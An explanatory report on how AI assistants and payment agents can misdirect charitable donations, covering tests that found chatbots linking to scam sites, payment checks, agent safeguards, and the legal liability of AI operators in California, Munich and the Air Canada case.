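A donor loses money to a wrong recommendation only if someone can take the payment. An invented charity usually has no donation page, so the money never leaves the donor's account. The risk is greater when the assistant confuses two real charities or links to a fraudster's site. No published case seems to show a donor losing money because an assistant recommended a charity. But in tests, assistants have linked to fraudulent shops and fake bank login pages. Agents that can pay for the donor also remove one of the donor's chances to notice a mistake.

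### Where payments stop and where they don't

Some ways of giving include a check on the recipient. With a donor-advised fund in the United States, the donor recommends a grant, and the organization that holds the money looks up the recipient, usually by its EIN, before paying. Many donation platforms similarly screen recipients by building their lists of charities from IRS records. Like any register lookup, these checks should stop donations to invented or lapsed charities but can miss recent closures and mix-ups between real charities.

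A card payment on a website has no such check. The card company looks for signs that the card was stolen, but it doesn't know which charity the donor meant to support. Bank transfers are a little better in Britain, where banks generally compare the name the payer types with the name on the account. This can expose a fraudster who collects through a personal account, but it doesn't show that the account holder is a charity. A cryptocurrency address has no name attached, and nobody can reverse the payment.

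| Error | Platform or fund that checks a register | Card payment on the site the assistant links to | Bank transfer or cryptocurrency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent charity | No gift | No gift, unless a fraudster has built a site | No gift, unless a fraudster supplies the payment details |
| Misidentified charity | The other charity gets the gift | The other charity gets the gift | The other charity gets the gift |
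| Wrong number | No gift, or a gift to the number's owner | Usually no effect | Usually no effect |
| Defunct charity | May pass the check, then come back or reach a successor | Fails, or reaches whoever now controls the site | Fails, or reaches whoever now controls the account |
| Lapsed status | No gift | The charity gets the gift, but the donor may lose tax relief | The same |
| Lookalike site | The donor never visits it | A thief gets the gift and perhaps the card details | A thief gets the gift |

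The row for misidentified charities has the same entry in every column because no payment system can catch this error unless it shows the donor who the recipient is and she reads it. A wrong EIN is dangerous mainly when the assistant has copied it from another charity, because platforms reject nearly all invented ones.

Some gifts reach an organization that can't use them as the donor intended. If a closed charity never claims a gift, the donation platform may hold the money and eventually pass it to another charity. If a donor restricts her gift to a programme that has ended, the charity may need her permission to spend the money on something else. Neither gift is stolen, but a donor who gets only a receipt may never learn what happened.

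### Fraudulent sites in assistants' answers

Researchers have tested how often assistants link to fraudulent shops and login pages, but apparently not to fraudulent charities. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, ran one of the largest tests. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about where to find the online shops, other sellers and regional sites of 151 brands (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Two rounds produced 6,795 answers, or 15 per brand from each assistant.

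*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT had the highest warning rate, at 24%.

These figures overstate the chance of theft. Podqi's definition of a risky site covered shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains (web addresses their owners no longer use). Podqi also counted answers that mentioned a risky site only to warn against it. About 9% of answers contained a risky site, so roughly 5% recommended one (0.09 × 0.57), and some of those sites sold knockoffs, which have no close equivalent in charitable giving. The share of risky answers fell from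 12% to 7% between the two rounds, held in the same month, so any single figure may soon be out of date. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports a higher figure, with more than 18% of answers drawing on a "fake, infringing or invalid" website, but this category is apparently wider.

The pattern of errors is more relevant to charities than the overall rate. Questions about regional sites and international delivery produced risky links in 16% of answers, and the assistants sometimes invented regional sites for brands that had none. Perplexity described a site imitating the clothing brand Stüssy as official and vouched for its goods. Asking for the local branch of a national charity is much like asking for a brand's regional site. Risky links were also about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones, which suggests that small charities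 would fare worse than famous ones if someone imitated them.

Netcraft, a security firm, used a much narrower definition, counting only malicious links. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes a June 2026 test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the 2,905 answers (about 49) and made up 0.28% of the 20,706 links. In one answer, Copilot's first link was a fake Wells Fargo login page.

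Netcraft's 1.7% is probably the better guide to how often an assistant's answer could send someone directly to a thief. But a village hospice's real website may be harder to find than a big bank's, though a hospice is also a poor target for fraudsters. Disaster appeals are probably the most dangerous case, because many people give at once to organizations they have never heard of.

Search seems to have changed the kind of bad link that assistants provide. In Netcraft's 2025 test, models based on GPT-4.1 produced 131 different site names for 50 brands. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbots Frequently Get Login URLs Wrong, Netcraft Warns* reports that 29% of these were unregistered, inactive or parked (registered but without a real site). Most such addresses lead nowhere, but anyone can register an unclaimed one and wait for visitors. By 2026, the bad links Netcraft found led to live sites that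 attackers already controlled. Netcraft attributes the change to assistants fetching current pages, which requires them to judge unfamiliar sources quickly. An assistant with search may therefore send fewer donors to dead addresses but still send a few to working fake sites.

Copying a website has also become easy. The data company Spokeo found 65 fake stores imitating 60 brands as of 15 November 2026, according to Focal News, and such a site can now take hours to build instead of days or weeks. A charity's site is arguably easier to fake than a shop's, because a donor who gets a thank-you email has no reason to complain, whereas a shopper whose parcel never arrives will do so within weeks.

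### When a closed charity's website changes hands

Recommending a defunct charity can also lead a donor to a fraudster. After a charity closes, it may stop paying for its web address, and anyone can then buy the address. Newspapers and other charities may still link to it, which makes the new owner's pages look well established.

James Brockbank of the marketing agency Digitaloft found in 2025 that ChatGPT was citing gambling pages on the former websites of charities. When he asked for casinos that offer a bonus without a deposit, one source was a page on the former site of NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018. About 9,100 other sites linked to that address, including the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg. ChatGPT also cited gambling pages on the former sites of a drug and alcohol charity and of another charity that he doesn't name.

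Some of the sites were still run by their original owners. Brockbank also found casino pages on the websites of a practising lawyer, an American summer camp and a youth coalition linked to the United Nations, and he believes hackers put them there. The summer camp's page looked blank because its text was white on a white background. An assistant can therefore use information from a page that an open charity has never seen, even though the page is on the charity's own website.

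Brockbank's examples show that ChatGPT could cite a former charity's address without detecting that the site's owner and subject had changed. They don't show that ChatGPT sends donors to hijacked charity sites, because he asked about gambling and the cited pages promoted casinos. Brockbank suspects that the sites' reputation and the pages' recent dates both helped the pages get cited. If so, favouring recent pages, which is normally a sensible way for an assistant to avoid outdated advice, could lead it to favour a hijacker's page.

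The fake copies of closed shops' websites that ChatGPT recommended are a closer parallel to charity fraud because they steal money and bank details. The scam-checking service Ask Silver discovered them, according to Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, according to TechChannel News' *Cloned retail sites seep into AI shopping results*. Removing fakes helps only after somebody has reported them. Unlike a retailer that is still trading, a charity that closed in 2018 may have nobody left to look for imitators.

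Donors should be especially careful when a familiar charity has a new-looking website and a register entry that shows no recent income, because the entry may belong to the old charity while someone else runs the website.

### Telephone numbers

Some donors give by telephone, and others call to check that a charity is still open. Calling a number the assistant supplied may not confirm that, because the number could also be wrong.

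Alex Rivlin wanted to book a cruise shuttle and searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number. The AI Overview gave him a scammer's number, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*. The scammer knew what the company's shuttles cost and where they stopped in Venice, and explained the fees convincingly, according to Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*. Another user, in India, called what he thought was a grocery delivery service's helpline. The supposed agent asked him to share his screen and accept a request for money. He later found that the company has no phone number, only chat support.

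Fraudsters post their phone numbers beside a company's name on review sites and message boards, and Google's systems may pick them up. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records that victims reported financial losses and unauthorized charges. The problem persisted in March 2026, when Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) summarised a new *WIRED* report. People have therefore lost money after an AI answer gave them the wrong contact details for a real organization, although no documented loss seems to have started with a charity recommendation.

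Most wrong numbers are probably not scams. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* is based on 178 questions about companies' telephone numbers that the marketing agency Seer Interactive put to seven AI search tools. An old number or one with a wrong digit would count as incorrect, so the 36% isn't a fraud rate. The error rate is still a good reason to take a charity's number from its register entry or latest tax return.

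### How many gifts are at risk

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 4,500 complaints in 2024 about fraudulent charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster appeals, with reported losses of about $96 million. That is roughly $21,000 per complaint, far more than most people give online, so many smaller losses probably go unreported. The figures also don't show how victims found the fraudsters, so they are of little use for estimating how much of the fraud involved AI.

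Few donors were using AI to choose charities in 2025. *How will AI tools affect online giving?* (Uchida, 2025) reports that 4.5% of 1,728 donors surveyed by Blue State, a fundraising agency, used it to find and research causes. In the Give.org survey that The NonProfit Times covered, 7% of donors said that AI summaries had influenced their choices. By contrast, 59% of US shoppers in November 2026 planned to use AI for holiday shopping, according to *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026). The surveys are almost a year apart and asked different questions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that donors could soon use AI much more.

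Blue State also analysed visits to 24 nonprofits' websites between January and October 2025. Visitors who arrived from AI tools made up 2% of the total and donated at about one-eighth of the average rate. Their share of the gifts was therefore

2% × 1/8 = 0.25%

or about one online gift in 400. When they did give, they gave $250 on average, compared with $210 for other visitors. They also stayed on the sites more than 70% longer. Blue State's Chris Maddocks thinks that most were doing research and didn't mean to give during that visit.

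The 0.25% figure probably underestimates the share of gifts that AI influences. A donor who reads a recommendation in ChatGPT and then searches Google for the charity's name counts as a search visitor. The data are also more than a year old, and AI traffic had grown by 1,000% in the year before. All 24 websites belonged to real nonprofits, so the figures leave out any donor whom an assistant sent to a fake site.

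An invented example shows how errors turn into losses. Suppose assistants prompt 10,000 gifts of $250, or $2.5 million in total, and 2% of the gifts are aimed at an unsound recipient, meaning one that is nonexistent, closed, fraudulent or simply the wrong charity. That makes 200 gifts. If the donor, a platform or a failed payment stops 80% of them, 40 gifts go through:

10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.80) = 40 gifts, and 40 × $250 = $10,000

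The 80% is an average, and some errors are much easier to stop than others. The 200 gifts might divide like this:

| Recipient | Gifts aimed at it | Stopped | Gone through | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent charity with no payment page | 90 | 90 | 0 | $0 |
| Closed charity | 70 | 60 | 10 | $2,500 |
| Another real charity | 30 | 6 | 24 | $6,000 |
| Fraudster's site | 10 | 4 | 6 | $1,500 |
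| Total | 200 | 160 | 40 | $10,000 |

Invented charities are the most common error in this example, but they cost donors nothing. Mix-ups between real charities account for 60% of the misdirected money. An audit that counts only nonexistent charities would therefore miss the whole loss. Thieves get $1,500 and could take more. If all six donors entered their card details on the fake page and the thieves later charged another $1,000 to each card, the theft would rise to $7,500.

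The loss depends as much on the checks as on the assistant's error rate. If the checks stop 60% of unsound gifts instead of 80%, the loss doubles to $20,000, as it would if the assistant's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%.

### When the agent pays

A donor who gives through a charity's website sees the page before she pays, so she may notice that what she thought was a literacy charity appears to be a hospice. If an AI agent finds the page and fills in the form, she may see only a name and an amount.

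Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can do this kind of work. *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on", and each one has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user still has to approve every purchase. But OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time, and Steele reports that the goal is to eventually give agents more control. If a donor lets an agent give without asking, only software can check the recipient before the money is sent.

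CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warns that shopping agents often can't tell copied stores from real ones. The evidence seems to come from tests like Podqi's, in which chatbots gave answers but didn't buy anything. Nobody seems to have published a test in which agents made donations and researchers counted how many reached the wrong recipient.

Paying through an agent could make some thefts smaller. ChatGPT Wallet replaces the card details with a payment token, so a fake site shouldn't receive a reusable card number. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical standard for businesses that accept payments from agents, gives each token a maximum amount and an expiry date. In the invented example, tokens like these should prevent the extra $1,000 charges, but not the six original gifts or the 24 gifts that went to the wrong charity. If donors saw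 fewer pages and only half of the unsound gifts were stopped, 100 gifts totaling $25,000 would go through.

AI agents may also be blocked from paying on a charity's real site. Steele notes that some retailers and service providers ban agents, and OpenAI warns that websites may also block them by accident. A blocked agent may look for another page that accepts the payment, and that page could be fraudulent, since a fraudster has no reason to block agents. An agent that can't complete a donation on the site it has checked should stop and tell the donor instead of searching for an alternative.

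OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two safeguards that might help, custom rules set by users and a separate check before a Dot acts. A donor could set a rule that the Dot must ask before paying any charity she hasn't supported before. The separate check would be most useful if it looked up the recipient in a register. If it used only the same web pages as the Dot, it could easily repeat the Dot's mistake.

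Confirmation steps differ in which errors they can catch:

| Step before payment | What it can stop | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprint or face scan | A stranger using the donor's account | Every wrong recipient |
| Limit on the amount | Large or repeated charges | A single gift to the wrong recipient |
| Approval screen with the legal name, number, town and type of work from the register | Most nonexistent charities and many mix-ups | Recent closures, and anything the donor doesn't read |
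| Software that compares the payment page's address with the one in the register | Most lookalike sites | An old address that has changed hands, and registers that list no addresses |
| Separate approval for each new recipient and each monthly gift | Some errors that would otherwise repeat | A mistake the donor approves the first time |

The most useful of these is probably the approval screen with details from the register, because it gives the donor a chance to catch mix-ups between real charities. If the screen says "Donate $250 to Quillmoor?", a donor who wants to support the invented Quillmoor Trust might approve a gift to the hospice of the same name. "Pay $250 to Quillmoor Foundation, a hospice you have not supported before?" gives her a reason to stop. Software should copy those details from the register entry for the account that will receive the money. If the agent writes them from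 its own earlier answer, the screen will describe the charity the donor wanted, even when the payment is going somewhere else.

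## What to do after an error, and who is legally responsible

A donor who notices a mistake within hours can often stop the payment. After that, her chances of getting the money back depend mostly on who has it. A bank may reverse a payment to a thief, but a real charity that received a gift by mistake may have no duty to return it. Legal responsibility for the assistant's error is much less clear, and no court seems to have decided a case about an AI charity recommendation. The closest guides are a California law on donation websites and two rulings about other kinds of AI mistakes.

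### A donor whose gift went to the wrong place

1. Call the bank or card company on the number printed on the card. Ask it to stop the payment if it's still pending, cancel any monthly gift, and replace the card if a suspicious page has its details.
2. Write to the recipient, or to the donation platform if it may still hold the gift. Give the date, the amount and the name of the intended charity.
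3. If the recipient looks fraudulent, save the assistant's answer and the payment page and report both. In the United States, the places to report are the Federal Trade Commission, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and the state's charity regulator, usually its attorney general. Tell the charity that the fraudster imitated, too.
4. Check whether the gift still qualifies for tax relief.

Card disputes work much better for fraud than for mix-ups. US credit card holders normally have 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error, such as a charge they never authorised. But if a donor approves $250 for the Quillmoor Foundation (a hypothetical charity), thinking it is the Quillmoor Trust, the charge is correct. British banks must usually refund people tricked by a fraudster into sending a bank transfer, but that rule doesn't cover a gift to the wrong genuine charity. In both countries,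 the donor's best option is to ask the foundation for a refund.

The foundation may refuse to refund a donation. The California Department of Justice's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's rules for donation platforms, treats a gift as complete once the donor makes it and notes that California law generally disfavours returning charitable gifts. If a platform can't deliver a gift because the charity is ineligible, it has to ask the donor to choose another. From January 2027, a new law, AB 2221, lets platforms send the money to an alternate charity that they disclosed beforehand, or refund gifts of $10 or less, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2221* (2026). A donor who gives $250 to a closed charity through a platform can therefore expect the gift to be redirected rather than refunded.

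Donors are often more likely to keep their tax deduction than to recover their money. Under Revenue Procedure 2018-32, they can generally rely on the IRS's published lists until the agency announces that a charity has lost its exemption. Suppose a charity automatically loses its exemption on 15 May 2026, and the IRS adds it to the revocation list on 11 August. A donor who gave on 20 June, while the IRS still listed the charity as eligible, can normally deduct the gift, but one who gave on 1 September can't. Donors who already knew about the revocation or were partly responsible for it aren't protected.

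The rule covers the IRS's lists, so an assistant's assurance that a gift is deductible gives no protection. The rule also doesn't help someone who paid an impostor, because the listed charity never received the money. A gift mistakenly sent to another real charity is usually still deductible if that charity qualifies.

### A charity that an assistant describes wrongly

1. Repeat the question in several forms and save what comes back. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* (2026) recommends recording the exact query, the full answer, its sources, the date and time, the location and the device. A search for the name alone may look fine, so the charity should also try the name with "closed", "merged" or "scam".
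2. Correct the records behind the answer. These may include the register entry, the Candid profile, evaluators' pages and local directories. Put a dated notice on the charity's website giving its town, registration number and current programmes.
3. Report the error through the assistant's feedback button. If it's serious, also send a written notice that quotes the false sentence and encloses the evidence.
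4. Ask the question again a few days later, and keep the results.

A notice about a mistaken report of closure should name any organization the charity was confused with. Google confused the Ontario bakery with an Illinois bakery of the same name. The Ontario bakery's website had no errors, so updating its own records might not have fixed Google's answer.

Corrections can be slow. Two Munich publishers complained to Google on 2 February 2026 that an AI Overview falsely linked them to subscription scams. Google replied that day that it couldn't process their email and sent them to an online form. They used the form, but a similar summary appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). A charity facing the same delay in December could lose most of its year-end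 fundraising appeal.

### The operator of the assistant

1. Trace the claim. The logs should show which model answered, what it searched for, and which pages and records it received.
2. Correct the cause. If the model guessed a registration number, make the software copy numbers from the register. If it used an old page, block the page or supply the date on which its information expired. If the software matched the wrong record, fix the matching rule and look for other charities that it affected.
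3. Retest the original question and several rewordings, with repeated runs of each. Include the charity's namesakes, because a fix that marks one Hope House as open could do the same to another that really has closed.

A few answers without the error are weak evidence that a fix worked. If the error appeared in 20% of runs before the fix, and the fix changed nothing, five runs in a row would still be free of it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and twenty in a row only about 1% of the time. The operator should also tell any donors it can identify who gave money because of the wrong answer, since they may still have time to act.

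### California's law on donation platforms

California passed AB 488 in 2021 to regulate websites that raise money for charities. LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 488* (2021) defines a "charitable fundraising platform" as any legal entity that offers an internet service to people in California and "performs, permits, or otherwise enables acts of solicitation". These acts include listing or naming charities "to receive donations" from donors who use the platform. The California Department of Justice's regulations define "platform" to include apps, software and other interactive online media, so a chatbot could be one.

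It is harder to say whether the law applies only when the donor gives *through* the assistant. Read literally, it might cover anyone who uses ChatGPT to find a charity and then posts a cheque. The California Department of Justice took a narrower view when a commenter asked whether the rules covered gifts made outside a platform. Its *Attachment A* says that, "at this time", the rules apply only to donations made or received through platforms, apart from some gifts triggered by purchases or similar activity. The commenter was asking about postal gifts and bequests, not AI, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

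| What the assistant does | Reason to call it a platform | Reason not to | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names charities | It refers donors to charities by name | No gift passes through it | Not covered |
| Links to a charity's own donation page | The link makes giving easier | The donor gives on the charity's site, which the law excludes from the definition | Probably not covered |
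| Suggests a charity and takes the payment in the chat | It names the charity, and the donor gives through it | Little, unless the Department exempts it | Probably covered |
| Fills in the form on a charity's site at the donor's request | It enables the gift | The donor chose the charity and pays it directly | Unclear |

An agent that pays on the charity's own site is the most difficult case. It works much like a browser with a saved card if the donor names the charity, but asking it to pick "an organization on ovarian research" makes its role closer to solicitation. The law exempts vendors that only supply technical services, such as payment processing, to a fundraising platform. An assistant that talks to donors and suggests charities would have difficulty qualifying for that exemption. The attorney general can also add new acts of solicitation to the definition as technology changes, so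 the law's coverage could change without a new statute.

A covered assistant would have to register, report every year, keep donations in a separate account and tell donors about fees and delivery times. It would also need each charity's written consent, unless it limited its description to basic public facts such as the name, website, EIN and information from tax returns. A chatbot would probably need a shelter's permission to describe the shelter's work using news stories.

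### What the good-standing rule catches

A platform may raise money only for charities in "good standing". Under AB 488, that means neither the IRS nor California's Franchise Tax Board has revoked the charity's exemption, and the attorney general hasn't barred it from operating or fundraising. AB 2221, signed on 27 September 2026, removes the IRS condition. The change takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date given in the Franchise Tax Board's note on an April draft, *Charitable Fundraising Platform* (2026). After that, a charity on the IRS revocation list could still be in good standing in California, so an assistant shouldn't treat good standing as evidence that gifts are deductible.

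The rule would stop few of the errors in charity advice. It mainly blocks charities on a list, such as those whose tax exemption has been revoked, and a charity that never existed wouldn't be on that list. Like other status checks, it also misses recent closures and mix-ups between charities. Another part of the same act is more relevant to mix-ups because it bans solicitations that falsely imply that a gift is for a particular charity. That ban might apply if an assistant's payment screen named the Quillmoor Trust but the money went to the foundation.

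Strict status checks can also hurt sound charities. World Central Kitchen, which feeds people after disasters, lost its good standing in April 2024 over filing delays and paperwork. The attorney general hadn't accused it of misusing money, but it lost millions of dollars in donations while it was running several relief operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2026). A smaller charity, Fresno Building Healthy Communities, couldn't raise money or receive grants for eight months. (The committee heard these accounts from the bill's supporters.)

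AB 2221 requires two warning notices, each with 60 days to respond, before a charity becomes delinquent. From 2028, a late or unregistered charity will also count as in good standing if the registry takes more than 15 days to process its filing. An assistant that finds a charity listed as "delinquent" should explain that this often means missing paperwork.

### Alaska's case against donation pages

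A platform can describe a charity correctly and still face a lawsuit for raising money in its name. In the case behind Charity Navigator's alert about itself, Alaska sued Charity Navigator, GoFundMe and four other organizations, accusing them of building donation pages from public data without the charities' consent. The pages covered more than a million nonprofits, including several thousand in Alaska, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Stephen Cox Sues FinTech Companies for Impersonating Alaska Nonprofits’ Identities* (2026). The state relied on its charitable solicitation and consumer protection laws, as NonProfit PRO's *Alaska Sues 6 Fundraising Platforms Over Unauthorized Nonprofit Donation Pages* reports.

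The case against Charity Navigator was about soliciting gifts, not about ratings or recommendations, and the consent decree that settled it doesn't decide what the law requires of anyone else. The case is still a warning to a developer who plans to put a "Donate" button beside every charity in a public database.

### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating most of the false claims about the two publishers, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. German courts had long held search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone reported an obvious violation. The court refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews, which it treated as Google's own statements. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual.

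PPC Land sets out the court's reasoning from the written judgment. The summaries used their own wording and headings, and included claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The first source cited didn't mention the publishers. If Google weren't responsible for those claims, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because no website had published them. Google argued that users know to check AI answers, but the court replied that the summary was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to look further.

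A charity that an assistant falsely links to fraud could use nearly all of this reasoning. A charity wrongly described as closed has a weaker case. The court rejected one of the publishers' complaints, about a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it true and the publishers hadn't proved it false. A working charity could easily prove that it is open, but it might still have to persuade a court that the mistake harmed its reputation. If the assistant accurately repeated an old web page, the charity also couldn't argue that the claim appeared in no source.

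The ruling is a preliminary injunction under German law, and Google plans to appeal. The court did not decide whether an AI company must check its answers before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. The ruling also protects the organization an AI answer describes, so it gives a donor no obvious way to recover a gift. In the United States, no court has settled whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for other people's content, covers answers written by a company's own AI. TechHelp points to a pending case that may test this. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, alleges that Google's AI confused it with companies the state had sued, and is seeking at least $110 million.

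### The Air Canada decision

In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages to a customer who had relied on the airline's chatbot. The chatbot had wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, as Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* recounts.

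It was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually favourable to the customer because he was dealing with the company that sold the ticket, on its own website, about its own prices. The closest match in charitable giving would be a charity's chatbot promising that a gift will fund a programme the charity has ended. BBB Wise Giving Alliance's AskGive would be a fairly close match if it misstated the Alliance's own accreditation of a charity. A case about ChatGPT describing a hospice that has no connection with OpenAI would be much less similar.

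### Where the duty should fall

The best argument for placing a duty on assistants is that only they can detect certain errors. A payment platform knows that the Quillmoor Foundation is a lawful charity, but not that the donor asked about literacy. The assistant can compare the conversation with the register. An operator can also fix a mistake once for everybody, whereas each donor would have to find it separately. Consumer NZ adds that when Google's AI presents a scam as legitimate, the victim or the victim's bank currently bears the loss, which gives Google less reason to prevent it.

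One argument for leaving the duty with platforms and donors is that platforms hold the money, already have to check a charity's status, and can stop a gift no matter who or what suggested it. Donors can also check a register in a few minutes. If AI companies feared lawsuits, their assistants might name only the Red Cross and a few other very large charities, or none at all, which would hurt small and unregistered groups most. Free speech protections are also an obstacle to making AI companies liable in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) that the First Amendment protects charitable solicitation, and AB 2221's sponsor used that decision to argue that even California's existing registration system may be unconstitutional.

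These arguments carry different weight for an assistant that only names charities and one that also sends the money. For the first, a duty to correct specific errors promptly after notice seems reasonable, and it would still let the assistant recommend small charities. The second should have to confirm the recipient's identity before paying, because there may be nobody else to catch a mix-up, and its operator should bear the loss if it skips that check. For paperwork problems like World Central Kitchen's, the assistant should only have to show the donor the warning and let her decide.
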